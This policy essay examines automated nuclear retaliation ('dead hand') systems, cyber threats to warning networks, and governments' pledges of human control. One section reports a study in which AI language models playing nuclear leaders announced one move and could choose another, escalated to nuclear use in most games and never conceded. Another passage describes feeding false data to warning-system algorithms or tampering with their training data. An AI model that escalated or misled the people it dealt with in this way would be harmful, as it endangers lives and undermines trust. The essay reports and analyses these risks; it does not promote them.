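In the second scenario, 82 percent of the teams that had the weapon but did not face one used it, as did 92 percent of those that both had and faced one. About 30 percent of the teams without the weapon still included it in their plans. If the target state had a dead hand, such an attack could have caused the silence that the system is designed to detect.

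Facing the cyber weapon mostly made players more cautious about using nuclear weapons. No team used them in the first scenario. In the second, nuclear weapons were used by 21 percent of teams that had the cyber weapon but didn't face one, 11 percent of teams that both had and faced one, and none of the others. Schneider and colleagues attribute the nuclear use to overconfidence, because teams that thought they could disable the enemy's arsenal planned more aggressive attacks on it.

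Some of the threatened teams gave up control over retaliation to make sure they could still retaliate. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another authorised lower-level commanders to launch after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy it had done so. Under that order, a successful cyberattack on the command system could have started a nuclear war even if it killed nobody.

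The game has limits. An average group had fewer than 30 teams, so 21 percent is about six teams. Schneider and colleagues don't count how many teams chose automation or delegation. They made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, and no opponent responded to the teams' moves. Only 16 percent of players said they had nuclear expertise.

If the leaders go silent for an innocent reason, the crew is the last check against a mistaken launch, and pressure to launch could easily remove that check. The crew could test other explanations by trying other radios or listening for civilian broadcasts. But they have no reason to do so if their orders treat a certain period of silence as the leaders' death.

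### Forged attacks and provocation by outsiders

An enemy has little reason to trick a dead hand into launching at it. The enemy's hackers would more likely try to disable the system, and might accidentally trigger a launch by cutting the wrong communications link. A third party that wanted two other countries to fight would have more reason to fake signs of an attack.

During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other, starting what they called a catalytic nuclear war. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, argues that AI and cyberattacks could let groups without nuclear weapons do this too. He gives the example of a false news report in 2016 that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. In response, Pakistan's defence minister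 reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was also a nuclear state. Israel's defence ministry then said that the report was fictitious.

According to *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, hacking individual sensors would achieve little against a modern warning network, because the network has many sensors and software can discard readings that don't fit. The weak points are the few hubs where computers combine the data. Attacking a hub's power supply would probably not stop it for long, since the hub should have a generator. Schneider considers inserting false data more dangerous, because the hubs' algorithms are especially easy to manipulate and operators may not understand how those algorithms work. Horowitz adds that an enemy could also tamper with the data used to train them.

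Operators who discovered the manipulation might stop trusting the system altogether, which could either prevent or cause a mistaken launch. Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023) suggests that leaders who feared an attack might not be reassured by a warning system that showed no attack if they thought hackers had compromised it.

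Hackers would find it hard to fool Perimeter's different kinds of explosion sensor all at once, but a terrorist group could set them off with one real nuclear bomb. If the group exploded it in Moscow during a crisis with NATO, the blast might also kill the country's leaders. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have presumed that a single explosion was an accident, but leaders killed by the blast could not make that judgment.

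The bunker crew would have to judge for themselves, with no way of knowing who had planted the bomb. If their orders required them to launch, they would probably attack the wrong country. If they had more freedom, they might doubt that an enemy would start a nuclear war with one bomb, just as Petrov doubted that one would start with a handful of missiles.

### An enemy that fears a first strike

A dead hand that is already on can calm both sides, because its owner has less reason to launch quickly and the enemy gains less by killing the leaders. Switching it on is more dangerous. A country planning a first strike would also want to guarantee its later retaliation, so an enemy that detected the activation could mistake a precaution for preparation to attack.

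Activating a dead hand also gives an enemy that already expects war a reason to attack before the system comes on, because retaliation is more likely afterward. In the earlier invented example, a dead hand raised the chance of retaliation from 36 to 68 percent. Keeping the system on all the time would avoid this problem but would expose it to accidents every day.

AI could add to the fear on both sides. Horowitz describes the worry that AI will speed up conventional war so much that a country could lose before its leaders had time to consider nuclear weapons. That fear might push leaders towards predelegation or launch on warning. He adds that this may not happen, because nuclear war plans already allow for rapid conventional defeat. Schneider thinks that if a small nuclear power such as North Korea came to doubt its control over its weapons, it would take little to make it strike first.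 North Korea's 2022 law permits nuclear use when the country judges a fatal attack on important strategic targets to be "on the horizon".

Pressure on the dead hand's crew makes no difference here, because the enemy's leaders decide whether to strike first.

### Two automated systems

If two rivals both had dead hands, an accidental launch by either system could set off the other. Suppose each system has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of launching by accident. Either accident would cause real explosions in the other country and might kill its leaders, so the chance of a war in which both countries fired would be up to about 1 in 5,000 per year. If only one country had a dead hand, surviving leaders in the other could learn that the launch was an accident and decide not to respond.

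More complex AI systems could react to each other less predictably. AI Frontiers notes that no country will reveal what its military AI can do, so opposing systems will probably first interact in a real conflict. Rethink Priorities considers a "flash escalation" in which autonomous weapons on a battlefield provoke each other and the fighting spreads to AI involved in nuclear decisions. It doubts this would happen, partly because battlefield communications are often too poor for fighting to escalate that fast.

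In *AI Arms and Influence*, the political scientist Kenneth Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. On each turn, each model predicted the other's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. The models never chose any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which included complete surrender.

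The simulation produced three all-out nuclear attacks, two of them partly accidental. To represent malfunctions and unauthorised acts, it sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one and revealed the change only to that model. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a broader campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the simulation turned both into all-out war. Two dead hands would face a similar problem, because neither could signal to the other that a launch had been a mistake.

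GPT-5.2 also escalated much further in games with a deadline. Its median peak escalation level rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. It lost every game without a deadline and won 75 percent of the games that had one.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The rules favoured escalation, since the side that acted more aggressively each turn gained territory, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that never made a concession may simply have been playing to win.

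AI Frontiers doubts that the study's results reveal much about real governments, because they would apply only if a leader handed the decision to an AI or followed its advice against his own judgement. Using a dead hand would mean handing over the decision, but one with fixed rules like Perimeter's would not bargain or choose among thirty options as the models in the study did.

An officer on either side could stop a chain of automated reactions if he had time to notice it. Depp and Scharre argue that people cannot watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly recognise a failure and take over. A crew that had spent years waiting for a dead hand to act would have the same difficulty, even if nobody pressed them to launch.

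### A war that nobody can end

Ending a war by agreement requires someone on each side who can order its forces to stop. A dead hand acts when one side may no longer have such a person. An attacker who had hit the capital by mistake, or who wanted to stop after a limited strike, might have nobody to call. Perimeter's command rockets would also broadcast launch orders to all the surviving silos, so even a small attack could bring a very large response.

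One team in the war game planned to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to launch if the country suffered a nuclear attack or "we lose the war". Its government could then have set off a nuclear exchange by surrendering to save its people.

Once the bunker crew had the power to launch, they might be the only people left who could keep the war from escalating. They could wait to see whether more warheads arrived, or try to reach the attacker. Public accounts of their checklist mention neither option. If they had to launch at once, nobody would check for a mistake, and both sides would lose what might be their last chance of a ceasefire.

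### Reasons to expect less danger

Horowitz gives several reasons why governments might avoid these risks. Militaries test their weapons and want to keep control of them, especially the most destructive ones, and they increasingly understand the flaws of algorithms. People also make mistakes when they are tired or angry, and good software could prevent some of them. Faster detection could leave more time to check an alarm. Depp and Scharre agree that AI could improve early warning, but they would respond to new threats with stronger second-strike forces rather than a dead hand.

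Better warning of an attack is a good reason to use AI in nuclear command, but it does little to justify a dead hand. A government can use AI to make its sensors faster and more accurate without letting a machine launch weapons or transfer the authority to launch them.

Horowitz thinks the main question is how confident a country is that it could still retaliate after an attack. A confident country has little reason to accept an unreliable algorithm to gain speed. North Korea or Pakistan might be more tempted, as might autocrats who worry that their soldiers would refuse an order. If he is right, the caution of American generals is weak evidence of what a more vulnerable state would do. He accepts that there is not yet enough evidence to settle the debate.

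Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest while an algorithm seems good enough for governments to deploy but still has serious faults. Rapid AI progress could shorten that period. People have long disagreed about whether careful management can prevent such accidents. Normal accident theory holds that complex systems with closely linked parts will eventually fail in ways nobody foresaw. People who accept it tend to think luck prevented an accidental nuclear war in the twentieth century, while others give more credit to planning and training.

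### Weighing accidents against deterrence

In a Rethink Priorities post, Oliver Guest guessed that AI short of a transformative breakthrough would make nuclear war about 30 percent more likely over the next 30 years. He attributed about 30 percent of that increase to governments delegating launch authority, so delegation alone would raise the risk of nuclear war by about 9 percent. Guest calls these numbers subjective and based them mostly on reading from 2022.

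A simpler approach is to ask how reliable a dead hand would have to be. Suppose a country faces a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a surprise nuclear attack, and a dead hand would halve that chance. The system would then prevent one attack every 20,000 years on average, so it would reduce the risk of war only if it launched by mistake less often than that.

A government could never show from experience that the system met this standard, because it would need about 60,000 years of operation without an accident to be 95 percent confident. Perimeter has gone about 41 years without an accident since it entered service. At the same level of confidence, that record rules out only accident rates above about 7 percent a year, and it rules out even less if Perimeter has been off for most of that time.

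The gain looks smaller still for the rest of the world, which would suffer most from a two-sided war, in which both sides fired. If the dead hand also raised the chance of retaliation from 36 to 68 percent, as before, the yearly chance of a two-sided war would fall only from 3.6 to 3.4 in 100,000. Almost all the benefit would come from preventing attacks that would have gone unanswered. An accidental launch at another nuclear state would probably start a two-sided war, so even one such accident every 500,000 years, on average, would cancel the reduction in two-sided wars.

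These results depend heavily on how likely an attack would be without a dead hand. If the yearly chance were 1 in 100, a dead hand that halved it would prevent one attack every 200 years, and a much less reliable system could be worth having. A government might well think the risk is that high during a severe crisis, when it would also be most likely to believe a false alarm.

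## Do present rules on human control rule out such a system?

Most nuclear-armed states have responded to such fears by promising to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these promises are political statements of a sentence or two, and none is part of a treaty. Most would rule out a machine that launches by itself, but they have less bearing on one that hands launch authority to an officer, as Perimeter does. A government could claim to have kept nearly all of these promises if its machine only pressed an officer to launch.

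### What the nuclear states have promised

The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, quotes official promises of human control. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to maintain human control and involvement in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" about nuclear use. Two months later, the Biden administration repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy, saying it would keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to "informing and executing decisions by the President" to begin or end nuclear use.

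The Trump administration reaffirmed this policy in May 2026 in slightly different words, saying that a human would always be in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The 2022 text covered every critical action, whereas a lawyer could read the new one as requiring only one human somewhere in the process. Nothing suggests that the administration intended this change in meaning.

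A posture review stops binding anyone once the next president replaces it, but Congress put a similar principle into the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under the act, it is American policy that AI "should not compromise" the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use requires "positive human actions". This is the only promise in the fact sheet that a legislature has passed, but "should not" is weaker than "shall not", which Congress could have used. The clause also applies only to AI, so it doesn't cover a dead hand that runs on fixed rules, as Perimeter did in every detailed account.

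In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* points out that the statement is not binding and that a formal agreement would need a definition of autonomy. A year later, a Chinese white paper called it essential that "human beings take the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

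Britain promised in June 2022 that, whatever use it made of AI, it would ensure that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". In February 2026 India's foreign secretary said that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Pakistan supports "meaningful human control" over decisions to use nuclear weapons and has urged every nuclear state to endorse it.

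Russia's position is less clear. In a May 2026 report it wrote, in an unofficial translation, that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters, with strict oversight by the country's highest leaders. This describes what Russia says it already does and doesn't mention launching. If Russia regards Perimeter as compatible with human control, it would have no reason to change anything. In 2024 Russia also objected to the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law doesn't clearly define it.

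The fact sheet lists no promise from Israel or North Korea. Israel has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public promise about how it would launch them. North Korea's 2022 law instead calls for an automatic strike.

### Votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution demands "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, whether or not they use AI, until countries have eliminated their nuclear weapons. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball quotes another clause, which urges nuclear states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI "will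 not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

Resolutions like this one are recommendations, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it, as RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, points out. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Several of these governments had already made much the same promise.

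Their votes don't prove that they want machines to launch nuclear weapons. The resolution also reaffirms that eliminating nuclear weapons is the only absolute guarantee against their use, so a government that relies on nuclear deterrence might vote no for that reason alone. But the United States and Russia also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

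The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference produced no common rule either. It ended in May without an agreed final document, the third review conference in a row to do so. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) reports that the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles and still could not get consensus. The American and Russian statements from that month come from national reports to the conference, so each is only one government's description of its own policy.

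Nuclear weapons have also dropped out of some wider efforts on military AI. Kimball notes that an early draft of the American-led Political Declaration on military AI, launched in 2023, promised human control over nuclear use, but the current text does not. A 2024 summit in Seoul included nearly the same wording in its "Blueprint for Action", which the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed. Kimball writes that this series of summits now lacks American, Russian and Chinese support. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that UN talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026 left open whether future rules would be legally binding, after opposition from large arms producers including the United States and Russia.

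### Three machines and what the texts allow

The wording matters most when a government wants to build such a system without breaking its promise on human control. The table below is an interpretation of each text, because no court or inspector has ever had to apply one.

| Text | Machine launches by itself | Machine hands authority to an officer | Machine presses an officer who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
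| American policy, 2022 and 2026 | Ruled out | Not addressed | Allowed, unless launch is the default |
| American, British and French paper, 2022 | Ruled out | Probably allowed | Allowed, unless launch is the default or AI is the only source of information |
| American defence act | Ruled out if it uses AI | Not addressed | Allowed, unless AI launches by default |
| Biden and Xi, 2024; India, 2026 | Probably ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |
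| Britain, 2022 | Ruled out | Probably ruled out | Allowed |
| China, 2025 | Probably ruled out | Allowed | Allowed |
| Russia, 2026 | Probably ruled out | Allowed | Probably allowed |
| Pakistan | Probably ruled out | Allowed | Depends on "meaningful" |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Ruled out | Perhaps ruled out if it uses AI | Mostly allowed |

A machine that launches by itself would break nearly every present rule on human control, but a government that wanted one could use Wu's argument that politicians make the decision when they set the system's rules. That argument has some force against Biden and Xi's statement, which covers only "the decision". It doesn't work against the American policy or the joint paper, because both also require a human to be involved in executing the decision. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would therefore break current American policy even if the president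 had chosen every response in advance.

Present rules mostly do not rule out a system that transfers launch authority to an officer. The American texts all concern decisions by the president, and if the president is dead and a machine has passed the power to launch to a colonel, there is no presidential decision left for a human to inform or execute. Most of the other texts require only a human, and the colonel meets that requirement. Britain's promise of "political control" is the strongest obstacle, since a duty officer is not a politician. Read strictly, though, that promise would also be hard to reconcile with a letter of last resort that tells a submarine captain to use his own judgement. The UN wording might apply as well, because a machine that gives a colonel the power to launch has arguably initiated the colonel's decision.

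Suppose an officer sees one screen, has ten minutes, and knows that refusing will end his career. If he turns his key, he would satisfy American policy, the defence act and China's white paper, because a human was in the loop, took a positive action and bears responsibility.

Some kinds of pressure on operators would still break some of the promises. The Pentagon's 2012 definition of a human "in the loop" requires a person to authorise an attack. Someone who can only stop an attack is "on the loop", so a countdown that ends in a launch unless an officer objects would not meet the definition. It would also lack the positive human action mentioned in the defence act.

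The word "informing" might rule out a display that AI produces without any human analyst. But the American version applies to information given to the president, not to the crew. The joint paper's phrase "sovereign decisions" may cover the crew slightly better, because an officer who has inherited the power to launch could be making such a decision.

The words "judgment" in the Russian report and "meaningful" in Pakistan's come closest to covering an officer under pressure. An officer with no time to assess anything exercises little judgement, and his control is hardly meaningful. However, Russia could reply that its leaders exercised the decisive judgement when they switched the system on.

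None of these texts sets a minimum time for the decision or protects an officer who refuses. Judging by public descriptions, neither does an order that President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026), the order requires the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it controllable, and to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days so that AI follows the chain of command. That would be a sensible rule against a machine that disobeys its commanders, but a machine that presses subordinates to obey their commanders would comply with it.

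AI Frontiers doubts that governments will ever let AI decide whether to launch, but thinks AI is already making people more likely to start a nuclear war, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. If so, the promises of human control are strongest against a system in which AI makes the decision, which is the least likely of the three systems.

### Defining control by what a person can do

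Governments don't agree on what the key terms mean. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity on "human control", "meaningful human control" or "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

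In a September 2026 article for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle Williams briefly explains why this is needed. She writes that it is unclear what meaningful human control would be if leaders depend on AI-generated assessments, or if AI has shortened the time for a decision so much that people are "compelled to rely on AI to keep up". She is writing about decision-makers in general, but her point also applies to an officer whom nobody has threatened and who still has no practical alternative to relying on AI.

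A usable definition would have to say what the person can do. For a bunker crew, it might set requirements that are easier to test than "meaningful" control: enough time to check the alarm, some evidence that has not passed through the same software as the alarm, a visible option to decline, and no launch if the crew does nothing.

Another approach, proposed in War on the Rocks, is to set a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch, since promises of human oversight do little to reduce that risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system wrongly reports an attack once every 100 years and that the ceiling is one mistaken launch every 10,000 years. Officers would then have to stop at least 99 percent of false alarms. If pressure to launch cut that to 90 percent, the rate of mistaken launches would be ten times the ceiling, even though the same officers were still in the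 loop.

The government would have difficulty showing that its officers met such a standard. Even if nobody made a mistake, it would need about 300 false alarms in drills to be 95 percent confident that officers stop at least 99 percent of them. The officers would also have to believe that each alarm might be real, which would be dangerous in a nuclear bunker. Still, a much shorter series of drills could expose a crew that approves everything the machine reports.

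### Time, information and firebreaks

Kimball wants nuclear states to give up plans that depend on prompt retaliation, which would give leaders more time and weaken the case for using AI to speed up their decisions. He also opposes using AI to choose targets for war plans or to adapt those plans during a nuclear war. He quotes Jack Shanahan, the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, who warned that combining many sources of data with AI could create "false confidence" in the result. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) sees growing international agreement that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch.

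Kimball's most concrete proposal is a "firebreak", a barrier in the command system that blocks any step towards nuclear use without human approval. For example, AI that helps to detect attacks would have no physical connection to launch authority. This would stop a machine from launching by itself, and could stop it from releasing codes to an officer. It would do much less for an officer under pressure to launch, because he could still read the machine's conclusion and act on it himself.

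### A right to refuse

An officer who has time and information may still need permission to act on them. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, studies how to keep one hacked or illegal order from controlling a whole automated force. He finds two kinds of check on orders from the top: requiring several people to agree before the force acts, and letting subordinates refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality. Commanders readily accept codes that keep outsiders from giving orders, but Torges writes that they often resist checks on their own orders, which typically can't be introduced without their agreement.

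A rule could give launch officers a narrow right to decline to launch when a specified piece of evidence is missing, such as confirmation of an explosion from a source outside the system. It could also protect officers who ask questions like Harold Hering's. A government would probably fear that this weakened deterrence, but a narrow right should weaken it less than a general one. After a large real attack the required evidence would usually be available, so an enemy couldn't count on the crew to refuse. The right would do little, however, if the system offered the decision to somebody else when an officer declined.

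### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear risks, wants all nuclear states to carry out fail-safe reviews. These are independent, periodic checks on how well a country's nuclear systems guard against accidental or unauthorised use. Williams argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier safety reviews, such as that systems behave largely as their designers intended and can be adequately tested. She adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators don't understand advanced AI.

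Of the proposals, a review is best suited to finding pressure on officers. Reviewers with full access could look at the crew's screen, read its standing orders, time its drills and ask what happened to the last person who raised a doubt. They wouldn't need to agree with Russia on the meaning of "control". But they could miss the pressure if they looked only for faulty equipment and rogue officers, because pressure to obey a valid order involves neither. They would have to ask whether the same pressure made the crew more likely to act on a false order.

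Not every use of AI would need the same scrutiny. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* treats programs that model how warheads age as carrying less operational risk than programs in nuclear command.

### A treaty, or less reason to want a dead hand

Several proposals would make the promises firmer. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball asks for a formal commitment to human control, ideally in a binding agreement, with independent audits and regular reports by military officials. The Future of Life Institute (2025) suggests voluntary national measures and a high-level political declaration, which governments could adopt faster. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* calls AI for automated retaliation "highly risky" and says states should avoid it.

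Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI in nuclear forces may offer more room for agreement than other nuclear or AI questions. It accepts that governments want to stay flexible while the technology changes, and that private companies complicate any deal, but it thinks these obstacles are overstated. Militaries absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not be out of date within months. Commercial testing standards are partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

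A ban on launch without a human decision would be the easiest to negotiate because governments already disavow such launches, though Perry World House notes that they have made no formal commitment to renounce them. A ban on automatic transfer of launch authority would be much harder, since Russia would have to change or give up Perimeter. A treaty against pressing officers to launch would have to regulate screens, deadlines and military discipline, which governments regard as their own business.

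Stronger second-strike forces avoid this problem by making a dead hand less necessary. In ChinaTalk's podcast episode *Nukes and AI*, the speakers argue that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command but that Russia does. If they are right, Russia would give up much more than the United States under a ban and would want something in return.

One country's stronger forces can also frighten its rivals. Kimball suggests that the five nuclear states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their long-range launchers at present numbers. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, and China has an estimated 550, counting empty silos. Under this freeze, each state could still make its existing forces and communications harder to destroy.

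### What nobody can see from outside

Satellites can count silos to check a launcher freeze, but they can't show whether a state is keeping a promise about how its computers handle launch orders. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists verification among the main difficulties for agreements on AI and suggests that states also set limits on themselves. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no way to verify human control over each other's nuclear weapons.

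Inspections would help less than they do with missiles. An inspector might see a key switch and confirm that no cable runs from the warning computer to the launch equipment, but engineers could add a connection or change the software afterward. A government worried about a decapitation strike would also have strong reasons to refuse a close inspection of its command system.

Pressure on officers would be even harder to detect, because much of it comes from orders, training and the treatment of people who refuse. A government can hide or change all of these before inspectors visit.

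A promise may change what a government does even if nobody can check it. American officials who receive a proposal for automatic launch can object that it contradicts stated policy, and members of Congress can ask how a new system fits the principle they put into law. Promises also give rivals something to talk about. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign-policy network, describes human control as a "modest but significant entry point for wider arms control discussions" with China.

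A promise of human control has the most effect on a government that wants its dead hand to deter others, because it would have to announce the system and so reveal that it had broken its word. A government that had never made the promise could announce its system with less political damage.

This doesn't help with an officer under pressure, because the government gains nothing by announcing his deadline or the penalty for refusing. It would rather have everyone believe he is free to decide. Outsiders would probably learn otherwise only from someone who had worked on the system, as they learned about Perimeter from Yarynich.
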